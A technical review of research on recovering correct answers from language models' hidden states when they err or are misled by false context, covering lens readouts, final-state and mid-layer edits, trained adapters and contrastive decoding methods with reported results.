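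With the logit lens, 23.2% to 41.8% of the main models' failures were readable, compared with 33.3% to 42.5% with the tuned reader and 27.2% to 30.8% with the trained probe. A control probe was trained in the same way, but with a randomly chosen candidate labelled as correct each time. It marked only 10.0% to 14.9% of failures as readable, close to the 11.1% expected from guessing among nine candidates. These failures therefore contain some information about the correct answer.

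The readers often disagreed about which failures were readable, and all three agreed on only 9.8% to 16.0%. Beating eight decoys is also a much weaker standard than Gao's top-ten cutoff, so a readable answer could still rank far too low for an early exit to output it.

The readable failures were somewhat harder to recover. The edit recovered 74% to 90% of them, depending on the model and reader, compared with 83% to 92% of all failures. The researchers also paired each failure the logit lens could read with an unreadable one that had a similar margin. The edit recovered the readable failures less often in all eight models, by 6.8 to 16.3 percentage points, and the difference was statistically clear in five. Some of these comparisons may contain matching errors, because the researchers linked records by question text and a few questions occurred twice. They fixed this in the Qwen3 experiments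 and found the same pattern, with gaps of 7.9 to 30.8 points.

The geometry suggests one way this could happen. In the Polish example, Warsaw started at 11 and London at 13, and setting T to 15 was enough. Another question could have the same cosine and the same margin of −2, but with the correct token at 13 and its competitor at 15. Setting T to 15 would then add only 2 to the correct token, while the competitor would rise to 15.8 and win. In the Qwen3 models, the readable answers started with higher projections than the unreadable ones they were paired with. But token vectors differ in length, and Ruscio and Thompson say their comparison does not establish that stronger competitors are the cause.

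The information in the middle layers still affects the output, but too weakly for the model to give the correct answer. Removing the correct token's direction at the layer where it was most readable lowered the final margin by 1.4 to 3.5 logits in the main models, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 0.1.

Another wording of the same question can provide more support for the correct answer. The researchers tested transfers between wordings on 18 to 45 questions per model. Copying only the late MLP outputs recovered 50.0% to 90.0% of first tokens, compared with at most 9.7% when the MLP outputs came from a different question. Copying late MLP outputs had a more consistent effect than copying late attention outputs, which fits Yu and colleagues' suggestion that changing attention alone may not be enough.

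### From the first token to the full answer

Ruscio and Thompson also made the edit during text generation in the main models, but only at the first step. The correct first token appeared in 82.7% to 92.5% of failures, but the full answer was correct in only 30.5% to 38.0%. The full-answer figures slightly overstate the benefit, because the same procedure without the edit produced correct answers for 1.5% to 5.0% of the failures in the Qwen3 models. This is possible because an accepted answer can begin with a different token.

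The edit has so little effect on the rest of the answer because it comes after the last layer, where attention heads at later positions cannot read it. They can read only the chosen token, so a successful edit has the same effect on the rest of the answer as typing the first token for the model. To produce the next token, the model still has to retrieve the answer from its parameters.

The first token can also fit several answers, as "San" fits both San José and San Salvador, so the model must still complete it correctly. In a misled case, the false text also remains in the prompt and can influence every later token. But a misled model is known to have the right answer in memory, so it may complete that answer more often than these models did. PopQA does not test either effect, so their sizes have not been measured.

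The other paper called *On the Tip of the Tongue*, by Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), supplies the correct first token as text instead of editing the final state. They tested 16 instruction-tuned models, from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three English question sets. Among answers with at least two tokens, supplying the first token corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. Ruscio and Thompson's results of 30.5% to 38.0% fall within that range, which is consistent with the two methods doing nearly the same thing. However, the two papers' results are not directly comparable because the questions, models and scoring differed.

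Larger models made fewer errors to begin with, but supplying the correct starting token corrected about the same share of their errors as in smaller models. The token corrected 40% to 50% of errors in every model, including those with 70 and 72 billion parameters, except the three least accurate.

The share of the answer contained in the first token matters more. On a multilingual question set, supplying the correct first token raised Gemma-3-27B's accuracy by 20.1 percentage points in English but only 6.6 in Russian, where that token is often a single letter. The benefit also shrinks as answers get longer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first token alone still fixed more errors than all the longer beginnings combined, so supplying more tokens has diminishing returns. A first-token recovery rate is therefore most informative for short answers that the first token nearly identifies, such as "Warsaw".

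### Finding the correct start without the answer

A correct first token is also a hint, since someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris without knowing the fact. Sok and colleagues tested whether models respond to more than the hint. They used questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely ones, and paired questions that asked for the same type of answer. They gave each model the correct first token for a question and, separately, the first token of the other question's answer. They compared the two in cases where the model had originally assigned both tokens about the same probability.

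Four models continued the correct start of an answer with more confidence than the incorrect one in 60.0% to 66.7% of questions, compared with 50% by chance. Their confidence therefore partly distinguishes correct starts from incorrect ones, even when the models would not have produced the correct start themselves. The effect is modest, and both starts made the models change their original answer at similar rates.

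The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B try 36 possible first characters for its answer and choose the continuation in which it was most confident. The candidates included a correct answer for two-thirds of the questions, but the search improved accuracy little because the model was usually more confident in its own wrong start. Picking the right candidate would therefore require evidence other than the model's confidence.

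*Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme version of this problem, in which a model can score the correct answer above every wrong candidate and still never generate it in 1,000 attempts. Such a model would choose correctly from a list, but the correct answer would have to be added to the list from another source.

In other errors, the correct answer already has substantial probability when the model chooses another. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, which covers Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, reports this in 16% to 47% of the instruction-tuned models' wrong answers, and the share rose with model size. The study measures the correct answer's probability by combining different first tokens that express the same answer. Reranking the model's top candidates could fix these errors, but it still requires some way to tell which candidate is correct.

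Ruscio and Thompson tried one edit that does not require knowing the correct token. They averaged the final states over all 500 questions and applied the readout to this average to see which tokens the model tends to favour regardless of the question. The average favoured the wrong answer over the correct one in 66.9% to 82.1% of the main models' failures, and common tokens tended to score higher. If models often fail because they are biased towards common words, removing that bias could help.

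Removing a direction associated with word frequency helped very little. It recovered the correct first token in 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% for a random change of the same size. In the Qwen3 models it did no better than the random change. A general preference for common words can make an error more likely, but weakening that preference does not supply the missing information about which rare word is correct.

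### Changing both scores at once

Raising only the correct token wastes part of the edit when it also raises the competitor. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, instead move the hidden state along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. Their method is called HDMI (Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention). At the last layer, it uses

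d = u(correct) − u(competitor)

h′ = h + s × d

where s sets the strength. In their tests, the first token was the one they wanted the model to produce and the second was the one it originally favoured. They prove that no other edit of the same size increases the margin between the two tokens by more. For an edit of size ε,

gain from moving along d = ε|d|

gain from raising the correct token only = ε|d| cos θ

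where θ is the angle between d and the correct token's vector.

For Warsaw and London, |d| is about 1.10, so each unit of change improves the margin by 1.10 instead of 0.60. Closing the gap of 2 takes about 1.8 units instead of 3.3. Warsaw rises from 11 to 12 and London falls from 13 to 12.

Raising the correct token alone can increase the competitor's lead. If the competitor's vector points the same way and is twice as long, the competitor gains two points for every point the correct token gains. No increase in T would then fix the answer, but moving along d would still improve the margin.

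The theorem covers only two tokens, so it misses a disadvantage of smaller edits. If an unrelated third token has a logit of 12.5, it outranks both cities once they meet at 12. Raising Warsaw to 15 would have put Warsaw above that token. The best edit for the margin is therefore not always the best one for changing the output.

Khorasani and colleagues tested HDMI on grammar, not facts. One task was to change the verb after "The key" from "is" to "are". They judged success with small classifiers that read a grammatical property, such as singular or plural, from the edited hidden state. On one set of Wikipedia sentences, HDMI scored 0.94 out of 1 for moving the classifier to the desired value in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Raising the target token without lowering the other scored 0.74, with about the same effect on an unrelated property. This supports changing both tokens' scores, but the classifiers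 do not show what the model would write.

Khorasani and colleagues also didn't calibrate the edit to normal answers. They took 30 steps along d, which doesn't change at the last layer, so this amounts to one step 30 times as large. Ruscio and Thompson's target instead keeps the correct token's projection at a level that the model reaches on its own. HDMI also requires users to supply both the correct and the false token, while raising the correct token requires only the correct one. In a misled case, users can easily identify the false token from the model's output, but they still need to find the correct one.

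A second version, *lookahead HDMI*, adjusts the hidden state at each step to favour desired tokens at later positions as well as the next one. This could in principle address the gap between the first token and the full answer, but the user has to write out the desired text in advance. The paper gives examples rather than an overall success rate. In one failure, the method changed "his" to "her" without changing the subject, producing "the boy with the red shirt took her own bag".

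### Training a correction on final states

A small trained network can change the final state without being given the answer to each new question. Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, placed such a network, called an adapter, between the last layer and the unembedding matrix of Qwen3 models:

new state = h + adapter(h)

The simpler of two adapter designs compresses the state of the 8-billion-parameter model from 4,096 numbers to 96, expands it again and adds the result to the original state. The adapter has 786,432 parameters, about 0.01% as many as the base model, which stays unchanged.

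The data were 31 facts on topics that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang. Each had a true statement and false alternatives in the style of censored accounts. Sanchez trained the adapter on 15 facts so that the true statement's log-probability exceeded that of the best false one by a set amount. Training also included ten general-knowledge facts, to keep the adapter from making the model less accurate on them. The comparison covers whole sentences, so it does not depend only on the first token.

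The adapter learned all 15 training facts in models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. On the 16 facts left out of training, it favoured the true statement for 11% to 39% on average, depending on the model and design, compared with 6.5% without an adapter. Individual runs favoured the true statement for between zero and nine of the 16 facts. None of the ten general-knowledge facts got worse, but the adapter had trained on those ten, so this is weak evidence that other facts were safe.

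The baseline is a more serious problem. In its normal forward pass, the 8-billion-parameter model already favoured the true statement for 14 of the 31 facts (45%). That is far above the comparison's baseline of 6.5%, and also above the 11% and 22% that the two adapters achieved on held-out facts in that model. The discrepancy may arise because Sanchez calculated the adapter scores with the model's embedding matrix, which may differ from the matrix it normally uses for output. Unless the two baselines can be reconciled, it is unclear whether the adapter would improve the model's ordinary answers to new questions.

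The generation test covers only three questions. The adapter gave coherent and somewhat more informative answers when applied at the current position in a 14-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model. For instance, when asked about Tiananmen, the model described protests instead of advising the user to consult reliable sources. When the adapter was applied at all positions, the model produced incoherent text. Sanchez attributes this to altered states that the model stores and reuses, but later positions do not normally use anything computed after the last layer. If the adapter was where the paper describes, both settings should have given the same output.

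These models favoured false statements without any misleading text in the prompt, so the experiment does not test misled cases either. An adapter for misled cases would need to be trained on misleading prompts paired with true answers, then tested on facts, wordings and kinds of misleading text that were not in its training data. It would also need training prompts with correct context, because an adapter trained only on false context could learn to contradict the prompt even when the prompt is right.

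## Removing the false answer from the hidden states

Researchers can subtract the direction for "London" from the hidden states in the middle layers, rather than raise "Warsaw" after the last layer. The remaining layers then process the edited states. Researchers need to know the false token but not the correct one. In a small test on one Italian model, the subtraction corrected 11 of 25 wrong answers, but none of the three about capital cities.

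### Subtracting a direction

*Directional ablation* starts with a vector v that represents the false token in a given layer. The simplest choice is the token's unembedding vector, u(London). The alternative is its J-lens vector, which allows for what later layers usually do to the state:

v = J_ℓᵀ u(London)

Here J_ℓᵀ is the transpose of the Jacobian lens's average matrix for layer ℓ. Write v̂ for v rescaled to length 1. The edit replaces the hidden state h with

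h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂

The subtraction sets the state's projection on London's direction, h · v̂, to zero. If v is the J-lens vector, London's score under the Jacobian lens, ignoring normalisation, also becomes zero. Other tokens can have negative scores, so "London" is not necessarily the lowest-scoring token. Later layers can also raise its score again.

The edit also lowers the state's projection onto other words whose directions overlap with the removed one. If the state extends 5 units in London's direction and the cosine between London's and Warsaw's directions is 0.4, the edit lowers the projection onto Warsaw's direction by 2.

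The method doesn't require the user to know the correct answer, since the user can take the word "London" from the prompt or from the model's answer. But the user has to know that "London" is false, because the same subtraction can remove a correct answer.

### Five ways to introduce a falsehood

Davide and Collovà tested the method on Minerva-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on roughly equal amounts of Italian and English. They paired 25 facts with false versions, such as that Mozart composed Beethoven's Ninth Symphony, and wrote five Italian prompts for each fact. Four of the prompts include the falsehood as a claim or suggestion, followed by a request for the truth. The fifth is a question that presupposes the falsehood.

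| Framing | Wrong answers (of 25) | Wrong answers with the correct token visible inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposed in the question | 18 | 18 |
| Appeal to consensus | 4 | 2 |
| False premise | 3 | 3 |
| Fabricated source | 3 | 1 |
| Leading question | 1 | 1 |

The gap is probably not due to chance. In each comparison with another framing, the model got 16 to 18 facts wrong only when the question presupposed the falsehood, and one or two wrong only under the other framing. It answered correctly on 21 to 24 of the facts under each of the other framings, so it had learned most of them.

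The paper describes the question as identical in all five framings, but 19 of the 25 presupposing prompts ask about something else, such as a population or a date. If the model gives London's population when asked about "London, capital of France", the answer counts as wrong unless it also names Paris. Part of the gap may come from this change of question. The change probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the other six presupposing prompts ask for the true name, as in "Who composed Mozart's Ninth Symphony?", and the model still got four of them wrong.

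### Eleven corrected answers

Davide and Collovà used the Jacobian lens to look for the correct token in layers 19 to 29 of Minerva's 32. In 25 of the 29 wrong answers, that token ranked among the ten highest-scoring in at least one of those layers. In these 25 cases, they removed the false token's J-lens direction in all 11 layers and at every position while the model generated a new answer. They then repeated the experiment with three other directions.

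| Direction removed | Outputs changed (of 25) | Answers corrected (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| False token | 22 | 11 |
| Random | 7 | 0 |
| Unrelated token | 3 | 0 |
| True token | 12 | 0 |

Of the other 14 answers under the main intervention, five partly improved, six stayed the same and three got worse. The two human annotators judged only the outputs for the false-token and random directions. For the other two directions, the researchers relied on an automatic text check, which found no corrections.

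Davide and Collovà argue that removing the true token's direction disturbs the output about as much as removing the false token's, so the corrections must depend on which direction they remove. But removing the true token's direction changed only 12 outputs, compared with 22 for the false token's. A better control would remove the direction of another word that the hidden states represent as strongly as the false answer. Even so, general disturbance is unlikely to explain why removing the false token's direction corrected 11 outputs and removing the true token's corrected none.

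The correction rate of 44% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 63%. That calculation treats the cases as independent, but some share a fact. The 25 cases cover 20 facts, and the 11 corrections cover only eight. Four of the corrections concern the same fact, that the kidneys, not the liver, filter the blood.

This matters most for falsehoods that a prompt states openly, like "The capital of Poland is London". Only seven of the 25 cases come from the four framings other than presupposition. The method corrected three of those seven, all about the kidneys. The results on capitals are also discouraging. The answer got worse for London as the capital of France, improved partly for Barcelona as the capital of Spain, and did not improve for Vienna as the capital of Germany.

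The 44% also leaves out the four errors in which the correct token stayed outside the top ten. If the method corrected none of them, its success rate across all 29 errors would be 38%.

### Side effects

The three answers that got worse had been wrong but informative, and after the removal the model no longer answered the question. Davide and Collovà found evidence of a larger risk when they removed the true token's direction on 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly. The correct name disappeared from 99 of the answers, compared with three when they removed a random direction. The sentences stayed fluent, as in "The Divine Comedy was written by an Italian author named Italian".

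This check was meant to confirm that the edit removes the word it targets, but it also indicates that always removing the answer a prompt suggests would probably spoil most answers to prompts with true premises. Twenty of the 116 prompts had true premises, and the correct name remained in only three of the answers to them.

Removing a single direction may not stop other models from using the word. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports the same kind of test on correct answers in three models. Qwen3.6-27B still gave 53% of its correct answers after the answer token's direction was removed. Of two smaller models that run the same layers several times, Ouro-2.6B still gave 19% and Huginn-0125 gave none. A misled Qwen model might therefore often still answer "London" after the edit.

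### Finding the truth and removing the falsehood

Davide and Collovà compared the Jacobian lens with two simpler methods. One was the logit lens, whose direction for a token is that token's unembedding vector. The other was a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads hidden states. They trained the probe on 640 prompts about 64 other facts to tell true premises from false ones.

| Instrument | Errors in which it detected the truth (of 29) | Cases in which removing its direction brought back the correct token (of 25) |
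|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 25 | 13 |
| Logit lens | 21 | 12 |
| Linear probe, layers 19 to 29 | 14 | 0 |

The four extra cases under the Jacobian lens depend on the top-ten cutoff, because the correct token ranked eighth or ninth under that lens and 17th to 21st under the logit lens. The four-to-zero difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.125). Even under the Jacobian lens, the correct token ranked first in only five cases, so reading an answer directly from these layers would usually have failed.

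A high rank also does not prove that the model has worked out the answer. In an early layer, the Jacobian lens showed several competing painters for a question about the Mona Lisa. "Paris" could similarly rank high partly because the prompt mentions France.

The probe's count is not fully comparable with the lenses' counts, because the probe indicates that a premise is false without identifying the correct answer. It also wrongly flagged five of the 20 prompts with true premises. When the researchers applied it to layer 10, where it was most accurate, it detected 18 of the 29 errors.

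The Jacobian lens had no clear advantage over the plain unembedding vector for removing the false answer. Nine of the 25 outputs were identical under the two methods. Someone who only wants to remove a false answer can therefore probably skip fitting a Jacobian lens.

The 13 restorations in this comparison and the 11 corrections reported earlier come from the same intervention. The 13 are cases in which the correct token reappeared in the text, apparently according to the automatic check. The paper calls that check unreliable because it can accept an answer that names the right entity but is still false, or even one that got worse. The two annotators agreed on 11 corrections after resolving their differences, although one had initially counted 13. They did not judge the outputs for the plain unembedding vector, so it is unknown how many of its 12 restorations are real corrections.

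Removing the probe's direction changed only three outputs and corrected none. This makes sense if the direction separates true premises from false ones in general, because removing it would not weaken "London" in particular. The researchers removed the direction in layers 19 to 29, where the probe's accuracy was about 61%, and not around layer 10, where it reached 77%, so the result does not rule out an effect in earlier layers.

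### Why the middle layers might matter

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson recovered at most 7.6% of first tokens in their main models by lowering the competitor after the last layer. The result in Minerva was better, possibly because later layers can still respond to an edit in the middle of the network.

After the last layer, removing the direction for "London" mostly promotes whichever token was second. Suppose London has a logit of 13, Kraków 12 and Warsaw 11, all three unembedding vectors have length 1, and both Polish cities have a cosine of 0.4 with London. Removing London's direction lowers its logit to 0 and lowers the other two by 5.2, to 6.8 for Kraków and 5.8 for Warsaw. The model therefore outputs "Kraków".

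An edit in a middle layer can also change what later layers add. With less support for "London" in the state, a later head might attend more to "Poland", or an MLP might retrieve "Warsaw" more strongly. Attention heads at later positions can also use the edited states, so the edit can affect the whole answer, not just its first token.

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, give an example of this kind of recomputation in Gemma-3-4B. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" at a probability of 92%. When they replaced the direction for "Texas" with the one for "California" at the word "Dallas" in layer 21, the model answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 89%. They had not added a direction for "Sacramento", so the later layers must have produced that answer from the edited state. This is a single example, and it swaps one concept for another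 instead of removing a false answer.

Later layers can also undo an edit by recomputing what it removed. For this reason, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removes an unwanted direction at all 80 layers of a model, citing earlier work by Arditi and colleagues. Ouro, a looped model that passes its hidden states through the same 48 layers four times, provides more direct evidence. When the direction of a concept in the question was removed only during the second pass, all 42 correct answers stayed the same because the later passes rebuilt what was missing. Removing ten directions at once left only six of the 42 answers correct.

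In Minerva, the false word is still in the prompt, so if only one layer is edited, attention heads in later layers could copy the word again. Removing the word's direction at every position in 11 consecutive layers makes this copying harder. The method may work only if the later layers can rebuild the true answer more easily than the false one.

This remains a hypothesis, because the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the layer. Ruscio and Thompson studied ordinary recall errors in other models, lowered the competitor to a typical level instead of removing it, and counted first tokens. Davide and Collovà studied errors caused by a false premise and judged full answers. They also selected errors in which the correct token was already visible. If that token ranked second at the output, removing "London" after the last layer might have been enough. A direct test would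 remove the same direction from the same misled cases, once in the middle layers and once after the last layer.

### Removing distractors in a memory task

A memory experiment provides separate evidence that removing competing content from hidden states can work better than adjusting attention. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The models did the *N-back task*, in which they read a series of letters and judge whether each one matches the letter N positions earlier.

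With N = 2, the last letter of "k, t, r, t" is a match, but the last letter of "t, k, r, t" is not, because the earlier "t" is three positions back. The models often mistook such near misses, called lures, for matches. With N = 2, the typical model answered "match" for 79% of lures one position away from the target and for only 4% of other non-matches.

The models could be failing to find the right letter, or finding it but still being influenced by other letters. When a model missed a true match, the attention heads most important for the task attended somewhere other than the target in only 7% to 16% of cases, depending on N. When a model wrongly accepted a lure, attention was usually on a neighbouring position. But a linear probe on the hidden states could still identify almost perfectly whether the matching letter was at the target or at a lure position. Gong concludes that the bottleneck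 is *readout*, meaning the use of information the model already has, not just the final normalisation and unembedding.

To test this, Gong identified 19 dimensions that distinguish the 20 letters used in the task. He then removed half of each earlier letter's component in those dimensions at every layer, except for the target letter. He measured the effect with *sensitivity*, d′, which is the distance between a model's average responses to matches and non-matches, divided by their spread. A model performing at chance has a d′ of zero.

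Removing half of the distractor content improved d′ in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N, with a median gain of 0.60. In the tests with N = 2 and 3, the median false-alarm rate fell from 23% to 9%, while the rate of correctly detected matches barely changed. Sharpening the attention of the three most important heads gave a median gain in d′ of only 0.05, and removing the same number of random dimensions had almost no effect.

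Gong explains the difference with a proposition about a simplified model, in which the decision is a sum of the real signal, content from distractors and noise. In slightly simpler notation than his:

d′ = (S + B) / √(D² + Z²)

S is the separation between matches and non-matches that comes from the real signal, and B is the average change in that separation caused by distractors. B is negative when lures push non-matches towards "match". D and Z are the amounts of random variation from distractors and from everything else. Removing a fraction α of the distractor content gives

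d′(α) = (S + (1 − α)B) / √((1 − α)²D² + Z²)

The edit raises the numerator by reducing bias and lowers the denominator by reducing variation. With invented values of S = 2, B = −0.5 and D = Z = 1, d′ is about 1.06 without the edit, 1.57 after removing half the content and 2 after removing all of it.

Sharpening one attention head can remove only the distractor content that head contributes. If the head already puts 90% of its attention on the target, sharpening can redirect only the remaining 10%. Removing the distractor content from the hidden states also prevents every other head from copying it.

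The proposition does not explain all the results. It predicts that complete removal works best, but complete removal raised d′ by a median of 0.46, compared with 0.60 for removing half. The limit on sharpening also assumes that the head attends mostly to the target, but it did not do so for most of the lures that the models wrongly accepted.

The answer in this task depends on letters in the prompt, so the model does not have to recall a factual answer such as Warsaw from its parameters. Gong's edit also requires specifying the target letter in advance, and he presents it only as a test of the cause.

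The experiment suggests two changes to the method used on Minerva. When Gong removed a single direction, as Xiong and colleagues had done in an earlier study, the gain was only 0.11. A false answer may also occupy more than one direction, so removing several could work better, though it might remove useful information too. Half-strength removal worked better in Gong's experiment, so a gentler edit might also have avoided some of the three degraded answers on Minerva, where Davide and Collovà tested only complete removal.

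## Combining several predictions of the same model

Subtracting the direction for "London" works only if someone knows that "London" is the false answer. Contrastive decoding doesn't require knowing the false token or the correct one. The model predicts the next token under two conditions, such as with and without the misleading text. A formula then raises the scores of tokens that are more likely in the more trusted prediction and lowers the scores of those that are more likely in the other. Deciding which prediction to trust is the hard part. In a 2026 test on five models, a method that weighs several predictions regained 62% to 91% of the accuracy lost to false passages, but it lowered accuracy by two to five points when the passages were correct.

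### Contrasting answers with and without the context

Write z⁺(t) for token t's logit in the trusted prediction and z⁻(t) for its logit in the other. The contrastive score is

score(t) = z⁺(t) + α × (z⁺(t) − z⁻(t)) = (1 + α) z⁺(t) − α z⁻(t)

The weight α sets the strength of the contrast, and α = 0 gives the ordinary prediction. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, defines contrastive decoding broadly, as a search for the token with the largest weighted difference between two sets of logits. The technique began in 2022, when Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues contrasted a large model's predictions with those of a small one.

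Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) proposed *context-aware decoding* in *Trusting Your Evidence*. The method runs one model twice, taking z⁺ from the prompt with its context and z⁻ from the question alone. It is meant for models that fail to use correct information in the prompt, the opposite of the Polish problem. LLaMA, for example, answered that Argentina had won two World Cups even when given a document listing wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Subtracting the prediction made without the document weakens the remembered answer.

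One test used NQ-Swap, a set of questions with documents in which a random name replaces the correct answer. A model scores a point for giving the replacement name. With α = 1, LLaMA-30B's score rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. It therefore repeated the false document almost four times as often, which is worse for someone who wants the true answer. When the documents were correct, the same setting raised accuracy from 23.8% to 34.0%.

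A fixed contrast towards the context therefore works well only when the context is good. *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports the same weakness for questions about images, where such a contrast beat most other methods when the retrieved text was good but did much worse as retrieval quality fell. The method in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) limits the side effects by applying a contrast only when it predicts a conflict, but it still moves the answer towards the context.

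### Reversing the contrast

To favour memory, the two predictions swap roles:

reversed score(t) = (1 + α) × logit without context − α × logit with context

The invented logits used earlier for the Polish prompt were 14 for Warsaw and 8 for London without the false sentence, and 11 for Warsaw and 13 for London with it. The table shows the results of different combinations of these two predictions. The weight τ is the share of the context prediction in the mixture and can be negative or greater than 1.

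| Combination | τ | Warsaw | London | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding, α = 1 | 2 | 8 | 18 | −10 |
| With the false sentence | 1 | 11 | 13 | −2 |
| Equal mixture | 0.5 | 12.5 | 10.5 | +2 |
| Without the false sentence | 0 | 14 | 8 | +6 |
| Reversed contrast, α = 1 | −1 | 17 | 3 | +14 |

All five rows follow one formula, which Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, use to compare existing methods:

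margin = (1 − τ) × margin without context + τ × margin with context

They consider only weights of zero or more, but a negative weight gives the reversed contrast. Here the margin is 6 − 8τ, so "Warsaw" wins when τ is below 0.75.

The reversed contrast doesn't help in this example, because the model already answers "Warsaw" without the false sentence. It only raises the margin from 6 to 14, and it can introduce a new error. A token with a logit of 5 without the false sentence and −9 with it would get a reversed score of 19 and beat "Warsaw", although its logit wasn't high in either prediction. Many contrastive methods therefore consider only tokens that are already fairly likely.

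When the misleading text can be deleted, deleting it is better than contrasting the predictions made with and without it. A contrast becomes useful when the prompt also contains something the answer needs. For example, a passage might begin "London, the capital of Poland, opened a new tram line in September 2026", and a user might ask for the name of Poland's capital and the date its tram line opened. The model can name Warsaw without the passage, but it needs the passage to give the date, and the passage may lead it to write "London". A good combination would take the name from the prediction made without the passage and the date from the prediction made with it, which requires a different weight at different tokens.

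Different questions can also need different weights. Suppose an older model scores Argentina 6 logits above Spain as football world champions, but scores Spain 2 logits above Argentina when the prompt includes a correct news report. At weight τ, Spain's margin is 8τ − 6, so the correct answer requires τ above 0.75. The Polish prompt requires τ below 0.75, so no fixed weight gets both right. A compromise might exist with other numbers, but any weight above 1 makes a misled answer worse. Jiang, Wu and colleagues show that most existing contrastive methods for such conflicts use weights above 1. Those weights can also distort the length of an answer, because the contrast also applies to the token that ends the text.

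Jiang, Wu and colleagues' method chooses a new weight at each token, based on how confident the two predictions are and how much they differ. They tested it on facts that each model could reliably recall, paired with a false passage. They report that the share of exactly correct answers rose from below 6% to between 16% and 33% across four model families, and that accuracy did not fall when the context was correct. Despite this clear improvement, the models still failed to give the exact correct answer at least two-thirds of the time when the passage was false.

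### Intent-guided decoding

Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, recovered more answers with a method that combines five predictions and takes the user's instructions into account. In *truth mode*, the prompt warns that the context may be misleading and asks for the factually correct answer. In *strict mode*, it asks for an answer based only on the context. For each new token, the method, *intent-guided decoding*, runs the model on

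1. the full prompt, with the user's instruction, the question and the context;
2. a prompt that tells the model to follow a short excerpt from the context, which a simple word-matching search selects;
3. the question without any context, in three different wordings.

The average of the three closed-book predictions represents the model's memory. Using several wordings reduces the chance of mistaking an effect of phrasing for knowledge.

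Before the main generation begins, an *answer-level filter* checks for easy cases. The model writes a short answer from the excerpt (the context answer) and, for each closed-book wording, one from memory. The system immediately outputs the memory answer if the closed-book answers agree with each other, the memory answer differs from the context answer, and it passes two likelihood tests. The memory answer must be at least three times as likely per token as the context answer when the prompt omits the context, and at least as likely when the model sees the full prompt.

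The last test is strict. On the Polish prompt, the misled model prefers "London", so the filter would not intervene. Such cases go on to *token-level correction*:

log p(final) = log p(full prompt) + λ × [log p(context) − log p(memory)] + constant

A negative λ moves the answer towards memory and a positive λ moves it towards the context. Suppose Warsaw's margin over London is −2 with the full prompt, −4 with the context prompt and +6 from memory. With λ = −0.3, the final margin is −2 − 0.3 × (−4 − 6) = +1, and the model outputs "Warsaw".

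Three calculations set λ at each token. A conflict gate first measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the context and memory predictions, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they diverge. The gate blocks any correction below 0.10 and allows the full amount above 0.35, so tokens on which the two predictions agree stay almost unchanged.

The direction of the correction depends on the user's instruction and on confidence. The method starts with 90% trust in the context in strict mode and 30% in truth mode, then adjusts this figure based on how concentrated each prediction is on a few tokens. In truth mode, the correction favours memory unless the context prediction's confidence score is more than about 2.3 times that of the memory prediction. Finally, reliability scaling shrinks the correction if the favoured source seems unreliable, for example because the closed-book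 answers disagree.

The researchers tested five instruction-tuned models on three question sets with correct contexts and three with false ones. The paper reports 500 questions per set, but every NQ-Swap score is a multiple of half a point, which fits 200 questions better. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers in truth mode. "Ordinary" means the model received the same prompt, including the warning, with its decoding unchanged.

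| Model | False context: ordinary | False context: intent-guided | False context left out | Correct context: ordinary | Correct context: intent-guided | Correct context left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.3 | 65.7 | 70.3 | 84.7 | 82.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.0 | 73.9 | 81.8 | 86.2 | 81.4 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.6 | 58.8 | 66.6 | 83.7 | 79.7 | 44.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.4 | 42.6 | 60.3 | 71.9 | 69.1 | 43.2 |
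| Phi-4 14B | 32.5 | 56.9 | 61.1 | 81.3 | 77.3 | 42.5 |

The warning alone did not protect the models. For all five, leaving out false context worked better on average than intent-guided decoding, but leaving out correct context lowered accuracy by 29 to 42 points. Intent-guided decoding kept most of the benefit of both using context and leaving it out, which is the best argument for combining predictions. The comparison with closed-book accuracy also suggests that most of the regained answers came from memory. These results are net changes over all questions, not recovery rates for misled cases.

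Choosing between whole answers was less effective. One comparison method prompted Qwen2.5-14B for its confidence and used a fixed rule to choose either the answer from memory or the one from the context. It reached 70.1% with false contexts, close to intent-guided decoding, but only 59.9% with correct ones.

Across the five models, 57.9% of ordinary answers to questions with false contexts repeated the misleading answer. Intent-guided decoding lowered this to 22.5%. The share of correct answers rose from 25.8% to 58.3%, while refusals and other wrong answers together rose from 16.3% to 19.2%.

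Jin, Yang and Chen then removed one part of the method at a time in Qwen2.5-14B. (Their figure for the full method with false contexts is slightly lower here than in the main results.)

| Version | False context | Correct context |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 73.7 | 81.4 |
| No token-level correction | 52.8 | 82.7 |
| One closed-book wording | 54.5 | 85.5 |
| No answer-level filter | 63.0 | 81.3 |
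| No starting trust from the instruction | 63.1 | 82.7 |
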